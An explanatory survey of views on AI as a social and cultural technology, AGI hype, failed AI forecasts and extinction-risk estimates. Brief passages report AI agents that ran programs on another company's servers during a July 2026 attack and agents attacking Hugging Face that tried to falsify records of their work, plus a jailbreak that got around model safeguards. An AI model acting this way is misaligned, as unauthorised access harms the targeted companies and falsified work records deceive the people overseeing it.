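The social-technology view starts with the people whose writing went into an AI model, whereas the argument over tools and agents treats the model as one thing that either follows instructions or acts for itself. The view began with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues set it out in the journal *Science* in March 2025.

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, reserves the term "cultural technology" for technologies that change how people pass things on, as writing and printing did. In a looser sense every technology is cultural, because people pass it on. A social technology organises relations among people, as a market does. The *Science* article argues that large models are both cultural and social technologies.

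### From human writing to institutions

The argument begins with the fact that people wrote the text models learn from, rated their outputs and supply their prompts. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi means this fairly literally, since researchers with access to a model and its training data can estimate how much each document influenced a given answer.

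The model then condenses and recombines that material. It gives a piece of text a probability by multiplying the chance of each word, given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The first stage of training adjusts a language model to make the human text it is trained on as probable as possible. A prompt supplies the opening words, and the model draws the rest at random according to the resulting probabilities. Most prompts don't appear in the training text, so the model treats them like similar passages that do, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing lets the model answer new questions, but it also blurs distinctions that seldom mattered in the training text.

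Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, concludes that models write by formula, and that this works as well as it does because human culture is formulaic too. Epic poets relied on stock phrases, and scientific papers follow a standard order. The historian Jacques Barzun distinguished intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, from intellect, the shared stock of methods that intelligent people leave behind. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it use it every day. Shalizi applies Barzun's distinction to AI, which in his view offers access to intellect but has no intelligence of its own.

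*Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Recht 2026) describes an experiment on whether AI can imitate literary style. The French writer Raymond Queneau once told a dull story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin had AI write its own versions, then asked people on a survey site whether Queneau or the AI had captured each style better. People chose the AI's version 55 percent of the time without labels, 48 percent with correct labels, and 62 percent when the researchers swapped the labels. Literary style is therefore formulaic enough for a model to copy, at least to the satisfaction of people taking a survey. The experiment did not test whether a model could have come up with the idea of telling one story in 99 styles.

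Proponents of this view also compare models with older institutions. Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and public administration, thought that people can process only a little information themselves and so rely on external arrangements such as markets and bureaucracies. He saw computers as another such arrangement. In January 1956, he and Allen Newell wanted to test their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, but their computer hadn't arrived, so they gave Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each a card with one part of the program on it. The group proved theorems.

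If models belong with print, markets and bureaucracies, people should ask who gains from them, who loses, and which institutions have to change, as they once asked about those. Farrell and colleagues expect a conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it, because each side profits when the other's contribution is cheap. Print got editors and libel law, and banking got deposit insurance, only after people had pushed for them for a long time.

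The earlier steps don't fully support this conclusion. Even if a model consists of condensed human writing, and resembles a market in that respect, it could still become part of something that acts on its own.

### A price and a chatbot's answer

The economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to explain what prices do. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and a factory on another continent uses less of it, though its manager has never heard of the mine. The manager needs to know only the price. Nobody can work out the cause from the price alone, because a strike or a new use for tin might have raised it by the same amount.

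When someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a shirt, the answer condenses advice from many web pages, and the person can use it without reading any of them. The answer leaves out who gave the advice and how many people disagreed, and may not mention that the method ruins silk. Farrell and colleagues call both the price and the answer "lossy" because each discards information that nobody can recover from it.

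A model trained to do well on average is likely to get rare cases wrong. Suppose 99 percent of questions are about ordinary shirts and 1 percent are about silk shirts. A change that raises accuracy on ordinary shirts by 1 percentage point and lowers it on silk shirts by 50 still raises average accuracy by about half a point.

Market prices and AI models both summarize information, but people correct them differently. A trader who thinks tin is too cheap can buy some, which pushes the price up. Someone who ruins a silk shirt by following a model's advice has no such influence on the model. Farrell and Shalizi point out in their Knight Institute essay that the largest models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals. The critic William Cullerne Bown objected to the comparison with markets because a market produces one number, while a model can produce text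 about anything. Farrell answered in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* that bureaucracies are a better comparison on this point, because people can use an official classification, like a model, for many purposes.

Farrell and Shalizi use the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade as an example of winners and losers. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that people could buy it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers and stored the crop, could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a more valuable grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed, but they had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked purely technical.

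Something similar could happen if a government used a model to summarise public comments on a proposed rule. Models are good at identifying common complaints but bad at picking out the one letter that describes a problem nobody had thought of. The letter's writer might never learn why it had no effect. Farrell and Shalizi add that people may have no word for what a model discards, which would make the unfairness even harder to describe than the unfairness the farmers faced.

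### Related accounts

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier bases a practical proposal on a similar idea. In "There Is No A.I." (*The New Yorker*, 2023), he describes large models as a form of social collaboration. He argues for "data dignity", under which a system would track the people whose work mattered most to an output, so that they could get credit and perhaps payment. This would require roughly the methods Shalizi mentions for tracing influence, though using them on every chatbot answer would be an enormous job.

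Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objects to talking about AI as a single thing. In "The Uncontroversial 'Thingness' of AI" (2023), she argues that critics who warn about "AI" can reinforce this idea as much as its promoters do, and that they could instead name a particular technique and ask what people use it for. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, makes a related complaint about what he calls "Zeitgeist AI", and cites a German report which found that many supposed AI projects in public administration ran on conventional software. Farrell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting their claims to large models.

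Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) is a history of AI as the automation of labour. He argues that machines have copied how people organise work more than how brains think. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, learned from a French project that had produced mathematical tables by dividing the calculations into steps so simple that most workers only had to add and subtract. Once managers had divided the work this way, a machine could take over the steps. The book covers employers and workers more fully than the *Science* article does. Its account fits jobs with a clear routine better than it fits a model that learned its skills from text without anyone listing the steps.

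*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a recent anthropological work, compares AI with scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared everything else. Production rose, but over several generations the soil declined and the forests began to die. Schmer-Galunder fears that models trained mostly on English text, and increasingly on text from other models, will do the same to knowledge. Researchers have shown that models lose variety when they train repeatedly on AI output. But Shalizi says that nearly the only artistically interesting AI images he has seen came from a hobbyist who trained a model almost entirely on its own earlier pictures. His example suggests that training on AI output needn't lead to uniformity when a person directs the process.

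### How this differs from the normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about how fast and by what route technology affects society, while Farrell and colleagues make one about what large models are. One person can hold both views, as the literary scholar Underwood does in *A more interesting upside of AI*. Farrell says it is much easier to reach his position from the normal technology view than from *AI 2027*, but he denies that his position lies between the two.

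People who see AI as a cultural technology can disagree with those who see it as a normal technology about how quickly it will have effects. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see it as a normal technology, expect economic effects to be delayed because organisations have to rearrange their work. People can change how they write, argue or look things up without any such reorganisation, so someone who sees AI as a successor to print has a reason to expect cultural effects well before economic ones.

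They also disagree about how strange AI is. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) accepts most of the normal technology argument but calls AI systems "deeply abnormal". Its example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for about a day in May 2025 answered most questions with debunked claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, possibly because of a mistake in its hidden instructions. Farrell builds on this criticism. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what AI will do to society, and he wants social scientists to supply them.

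Farrell and Shalizi differ most from Narayanan and Kapoor over what limits AI. Farrell and Shalizi think that even something close to AGI would still lose some information, because every statistical model gives up some accuracy in unusual situations to do better in common ones. Narayanan and Kapoor place the important limits outside the model. If a model became better than experienced officials at handling unusual cases, that would undermine an important argument of Farrell and Shalizi's but leave Narayanan and Kapoor's largely unaffected. Even if AI always loses some information, though, it won't necessarily always lose more than people do, since officials overlook things too.

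### Training by trial and error

Critics can accept that models come from human text but deny that this limits them. A chess player who learns from books can later beat the people who wrote them. The objection has become stronger as developers have relied more on trial and error, which goes beyond matching human writing. A model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

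The mathematics shows how far this can go. In one common method, the developer rewards good answers and applies a penalty as the model moves away from its starting point. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × e^(r/β)

Here *p* is the probability that the original model gave the answer, *r* is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model found a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The new model would find a correct proof about 69 percent of the time. An answer the original model could never give would still have no chance, so the human text still matters. But training can make a rare result the usual one, and developers can then repeat the process from the improved model.

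Shalizi anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to his 2025 post, where he wrote that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from its source text and that he thought the possibilities were "huge". The footnote is hard to reconcile with the post's main text, which compares worrying about models becoming uncontrollable to having nightmares about library card catalogues. The objection is a bigger problem for Rehak, who maintains that language models can only imitate the style of existing texts.

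Mathematics is a good test of Shalizi's claim that AI is not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence", because a proof is valid or invalid whoever produced it. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, solved number 728 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still had to decide what the problem meant because Erdős's wording was unclear. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI had solved it more or less on its own and that the solution was new as far as anyone knew, although similar results with similar proofs already existed.

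GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems is weaker evidence of originality. Outsiders wrote the problems, but they already had the answers. A proof that a company has announced but nobody outside has checked isn't yet evidence for either side.

The Erdős result partly fits Shalizi's description, since the AI seems to have applied known methods in a new way. But mathematicians spend much of their time solving problems this way too. Shalizi could reply that this is what he means by synthesis, but if every new proof counts as synthesis, no proof could show that he was wrong. A better test would be whether an AI can produce a new concept that mathematicians can't find in earlier work and that they go on to use themselves. Shalizi has said that he doesn't know whether models can achieve anything beyond individual human minds, and that "maybe we'll find out".

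Underwood offers a more generous version of the view, in which models' origins in human culture do not limit what they can do. Writing began as a way to record speech, but it later made possible the novel, the index and the scientific paper, none of which anyone could have produced by speaking. He hopes that models will let people compare and edit whole ways of thinking.

### Systems that nobody controls

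Farrell and Shalizi don't intend their comparison of AI with markets and bureaucracies to be reassuring, even though both are familiar. AI engineers sometimes call language models "shoggoths", after the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their masters. Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which can ruin a person's life without being capable of caring. Their worst example is Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved.

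The statistics had no goals, so a system can evidently do terrible harm without being an agent. Someone who fears losing control of AI could therefore accept the comparison with markets and states and be just as afraid. Farrell and colleagues would answer that people did build institutions to restrain markets and states. But this took decades, and often came after a disaster. It is reassuring only if people also have that much time to respond to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that they will, but this doesn't follow from the comparison.

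### Agents and card catalogues

Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that AI agents make the critics' task harder because companies sell them as systems that build things, not just know things. A library catalogue helps people find what others have written, whereas the agents in the July 2026 attack wrote programs and ran them on another company's servers.

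According to Shalizi, telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. This may well explain why agents told to act like hackers wrote what hackers write. But when a computer runs that text as commands, the effects are the same as if a hacker had typed them. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, which found that models tend to become less coherent the longer they reason, and that larger models don't readily solve the problem. The July agents' behavior partly supports this finding, because they kept a joint project going for days but to no purpose.

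Bureaucracy is a better comparison for these agents than the library, given how they organised themselves. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which builds on the *Science* article, develops this part of the view. It argues that an intelligence explosion "is already here", in the debates inside reasoning models, in people's work alongside AI and in groups of agents that multiply and collaborate, and asks whether people will build institutions to match.

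The July agents were large models with extra software around them, whereas the *Science* article had expected any true agent to be a different kind of machine. They did damage even if they did not meet the article's strict definition of an agent.

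## The social role of predictions about AGI

Sociologists of technology study predictions about machines and what happens when investors, engineers and governments act on those predictions. Some conclude that predictions of AGI have spread largely because they are useful to the companies that make them.

### How a forecast can help itself come true

Sociologists call an expectation performative when it helps bring about what it describes. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that the growth would continue. He later slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and chip makers came to treat it as a schedule. Each company expected its rivals to meet the schedule and spent heavily to keep up, so the forecast stayed roughly right for decades.

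Predictions of AGI attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round for a technology startup, with the explicit aim of pursuing AGI. The money pays for chips and researchers, which lead to better models, and better models make the next prediction easier to believe.

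Belief alone can't produce AGI, though. Investors who believe in it can pay for the experiments but can't make them succeed, whereas a sound bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Some forecasts can also make the outcomes they predict less likely. *AI 2027* includes a grim ending partly to encourage people to avoid it.

If AGI forecasts help bring about what they predict, they should make AI progress faster than it would otherwise be. Someone who stresses this effect therefore has a reason to take the forecasts more seriously, at least where the obstacle to progress is a lack of money.

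### Shared pictures of the future

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a picture of a desirable future that many people share, institutions support and leaders act out in public. They developed the idea by comparing how the United States and South Korea presented nuclear power. Such a picture is broader than a forecast and includes an idea of who should be in charge. If it takes hold, people may stop considering other futures even though no one has argued against them.

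In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett applies the idea to private companies through a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times as long). Barkett finds that both essays present AGI as part of the natural course of history and share three other features. Both men distance themselves from hype before making large promises. Amodei, for instance, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan. Both mention risks without adjusting their optimistic forecasts to account for them. Both also make their companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning them. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but the future he describes depends on a company very like it.

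Barkett argues that two rivals with good reasons to sound different would be unlikely to write so similarly unless their position pushed them to. Two essays can't establish this. A better test would include an essay by an academic with nothing to sell, or by the head of a fusion company. If the academic's essay had the same features, the position of AI companies would not explain them. Barkett also acknowledges having no evidence about whether the essays persuaded readers.

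The point about risk is also less clear than it looks. Barkett's test is whether an admission of uncertainty narrows the claims that follow. Amodei lists five limits on what even a very intelligent AI could do, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He then predicts that biology will advance at least ten times as fast, and remains open to a hundred times or more. The limits seem to have narrowed his claims only a little. In any case, Barkett's complaint is that two executives' visions can't replace a wider public discussion, not that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

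### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves describes "deep hype", in which the promise is so large and distant that nobody can check it. This allows the excitement to last much longer than ordinary hype about a new product, which fades if the product disappoints.

The paper finds nine areas of uncertainty in statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Vagueness in all nine areas helps the promoters because each investor can imagine a different AGI. Promoters of a narrowly defined product such as insulin don't have this advantage, since everyone knows what it is supposed to do.

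OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that definition without meeting the one in OpenAI's charter, which is based on the work a system can do.

The argument about dates is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, and cites forecasts by four people. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested 2030. These are different people describing partly different things, so the list can't show that anyone changed their forecast in response to funding or competition. Legg also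 gave his date more than a decade before the current boom. A better test would compare one person's forecasts over many years with their company's funding rounds.

The paper also gives no rule for choosing the statements it examines, and it assumes part of its conclusion. It first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial but later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If AGI turns out to be feasible, some of what the paper calls fiction was forecasting.

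### Where the goal came from

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the origins of the pursuit of AGI in seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which hopes to improve on human biology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit have their roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that the prejudices of eugenics persist among people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability.

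Torres also compares effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, with effective altruists, many of whom fear it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres's conclusion that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical". The groups may share a vision of the distant future, but they disagree about whether to build AGI now, which matters more to everyone else.

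This history may help explain why AGI became a popular goal. It can't show whether AGI is possible, just as the history of alchemy can't show whether a chemical theory is true. It is also weak evidence about any particular engineer. According to a summary by Globaia, many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. In a position paper for a leading machine learning conference, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reach a similar conclusion from the standpoint of research practice. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

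- People use one word for different goals and think they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't fail.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- Luck or incentives select a goal that has little else to recommend it.
- Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Other disciplines, and the people AI affects, have little say.

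Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with many specific goals, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out that keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better would work. But they think the word has so much cultural weight that a careful definition wouldn't stop the hype.

Their advice is about what researchers should aim for, so it is compatible with almost any forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares also want companies to stop trying to build AGI, because they fear the companies will succeed.

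### Whether fear serves the companies

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that people can use both utopian and dystopian accounts of AGI to support "calls for more power and resources". An opinion piece in ITWeb states more bluntly that AI first needed money to deliver abundance, and that its dangers are now "another reason to ask for more money".

Warnings about AGI could benefit the companies that make them. If a company warns that its product might end civilisation, customers may conclude that the product is powerful, and governments may think they need the company's experts to regulate it. Investors may worry that a less careful rival will reach AGI first. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that Altman has warned the US Senate about AGI while backing Worldcoin, a venture that offers identity checks and financial services for a world full of AI.

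But a motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, then hears an AI company predict it. If the company would be 90 percent likely to say this if AGI were coming and 80 percent likely to say it anyway, the chance should rise only to about 22 percent:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

The prediction is very weak evidence. But someone who discovers the company's motive should go back to their earlier estimate of about 20 percent, not down to zero, because the other evidence for and against AGI hasn't changed.

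Warnings are more informative when people give something up to issue them. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in protest. Their resignations are good evidence that they mean what they say, though sincere people are often wrong. Leaving can also bring attention, donations and book sales.

Companies have also sometimes acted against their immediate interests. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models. The pause followed several security incidents and may help protect the company from lawsuits and regulators, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI fears superintelligence. But pausing is expensive, which makes advertising an unlikely motive.

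A company that calls its product dangerous makes restrictions on it easier to justify. According to a Techdirt article by Mike Masnick, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick thinks Anthropic's earlier warnings about such models fell somewhere between marketing and appropriate caution. The immediate cause of the controls was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, so the warnings may have had little to do with the decision.

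The critics can fairly reply that their charge doesn't require anyone to be lying. Barkett expressly denies that the tensions in Amodei's essay show bad faith. A researcher can leave an AI company and still share its belief that the technology is nearly unstoppable. On this version of the charge, the problem is that people with this belief decide what everyone else discusses. Some critics do question motives. The description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which Bender co-hosts, refers to "'AI safety' grifters".

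The claim that warnings about human extinction distract people from AI's present harms is partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read about AI as a threat to human survival. Reading this made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The warnings therefore don't seem to distract the public, at least in a survey, but they could still distract legislators, who have limited time to spend on AI.

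Calling AI normal can also serve commercial interests. The ITWeb piece compares AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, but those companies played down the dangers of their products. A firm that wants light regulation has the same reason to call AI just another useful tool. It can also appeal to AI's expected benefits, as the investor Marc Andreessen does when he calls preventable deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder". The reason for discounting alarming claims from interested parties is also a reason to discount reassuring ones. This applies more to companies that might borrow the phrase "normal technology" than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell AI and don't oppose regulating it.

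### The coverage of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the programme.

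Prospect found the reaction odd, because people had been issuing such warnings for years, and complained that journalists had hardly asked what the claims were based on. Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks the press believes people in the industry whether they are hopeful or afraid, but ignores critics or puts them in the "sceptics box".

She has a strong case about the 10 percent. People who train AI models know a lot about what the models can do, but the chance of extinction also depends on governments, armies and how well societies respond. AI researchers have no special knowledge of those. Hinton won his Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, not for forecasting, and his prediction about radiologists was wrong. But Coxon also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As a former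 insider, he is a good source on what his colleagues believe. Reporters could have used him as a source on that without treating him as an authority on extinction.

Bender's principle also applies to critics. A linguist's training is more useful for judging whether a model understands a sentence than whether it can break into a server.

Some people on the political right doubted Coxon for a different reason. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Althouse's blog post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), reported that they accused him, "with little evidence", of being a plant meant to scare lawmakers into restricting the industry. He said he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before posting it. One critic can thus see this kind of warning as an advertisement for the AI industry and another as an attack on it. Both could be right if new rules would hurt small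 companies more than large ones, but that claim would need evidence.

### Forecasts that failed

AI researchers have made confident forecasts since the field began, often when they needed money. Rehak notes that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which promised significant progress in two months, was also a request for research funds.

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still cannot. Press reports sometimes exaggerated more. In 1958 the perceptron, an early neural network, learned in a demonstration to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* described it as the embryo of a machine that the US Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and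 be conscious.

Sceptics have also made embarrassing predictions. After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably earn A grades on his exams before 2029, and GPT-4 earned its first A that March.

Professional forecasters have also been too cautious. In 2021 a group of them expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

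In these examples, the optimists erred most about broad abilities, such as doing any human work, and the sceptics about single tasks with a clear score. This fits the gap between benchmarks and usefulness, but people remember these forecasts because they are embarrassing, so they aren't a fair sample. In a more systematic study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that they strongly tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. Because the predicted date kept receding, the predictions were probably based on little evidence.

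The history of premature forecasts is a reason to distrust a confident date for AGI, but a weak reason to think AGI is far away, because a forecast can be premature for seventy years and then come true. Today's forecasters also have measured trends that Herbert Simon lacked, although they can't know from a trend whether it will continue.

### The AI effect

Forecasts of AGI are hard to score when people change their minds about what counts as success. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess, speech recognition and reading printed text. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with summarising it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Rehak mentions that the proposed milestones for AGI have moved from beating the chess champion to generating text, and treats this as a reason to doubt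 claims about AGI. Someone who expects superintelligence could cite the same change as proof that sceptics never concede anything.

People are sometimes right to change the test for machine intelligence. Chess, like the bar exam, turned out to be a better test of people than of machines, because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Critics can reasonably drop a test for that reason, but not just because a machine has passed it. They can show which reason they have by naming what the old test missed and proposing a new one before a machine passes it.

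People sometimes attribute human qualities to programs that lack them, which computer scientists call the ELIZA effect. The name comes from a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words into questions or giving stock replies such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum was astonished that people credited it with empathy.

Some sceptical claims cannot be tested. Rehak writes that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con", because lying and conning require knowledge of the truth and a model of the other party. If this is a definition, nothing a system did could count against it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their work, which is relevant if Rehak is instead making a claim about what systems can do.

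## How each view judges catastrophic risk

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent. People in AI safety often use such estimates to decide how much effort a danger deserves. They calculate expected value, which treats a 10 percent chance of a loss U as equivalent to a certain loss of 0.1 × U. A town that faces a 10 percent chance of a £50 million flood should therefore be willing to pay up to £5 million for a wall that removes the risk.

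A 1 percent chance of human extinction, which would kill all eight billion people alive, counts as 80 million expected deaths and would justify very expensive precautions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* uses this reasoning to argue that a low-probability risk isn't necessarily a low priority. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even the smallest chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the reward would be infinite.

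However, a policy's value depends on how much it changes the risk. Cutting the chance from 10 percent to 9 percent gains 0.01 × U, and raising it to 11 percent loses the same amount. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people are often unsure even whether a policy will help or harm. If a policy is as likely to raise the risk by one percentage point as to lower it by one, its expected benefit is zero, however large U is.

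### Where the probabilities come from

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that nobody has sound probabilities to put into the calculation. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". A poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from a precise model, the pack of cards. Astronomers use both methods for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use nuclear test data to work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy world agriculture.

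Forecasters have neither a reference class for AI catastrophe nor a precise model of it. They have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some models assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that were right, it wouldn't help predict whether people could control the AGI.

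Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ greatly. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Median | High estimate (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
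| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Individual estimates differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a list from a campaign group's website in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun gives 0 percent, Geoffrey Hinton about 50 percent and Eliezer Yudkowsky almost 100 percent. These people may not all be answering the same question, since some estimates cover a decade and others have no date. People also disagree about what counts as a high number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

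Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. She therefore rates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. But few questions concern such rare events, and each mistake barely worsens her score. Proving her the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared-error score.

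This calculation assumes that the events' true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A test made up only of rare events would reveal her error much sooner. If she correctly gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none of them happened. But this test would show that she overrates rare dangers in general, which isn't much evidence about AI.

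A Metaculus employee defended forecasts of this kind in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, noting that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. The post gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus's combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before it happened, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. This was a useful forecast of an unusual event, but countries have invaded their neighbours many times before.

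The post also describes a hypothetical person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The mistake partly supports the post's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely". It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it shows how easily people can make up inconsistent numbers.

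Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object to governments using these numbers to justify restrictions, because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine. But their scepticism about such forecasts also weakens their claim, in the same essay, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that nobody can be confident of that claim either if the forecasts are this unreliable.

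### The asteroid and the war

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid 2024 YR4 to explain what they mean by a "speculative risk". A telescope in Chile first observed it in December 2024, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4*. By late January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 percent, and the estimate later rose to about 2 percent. On February 24, the network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 percent.

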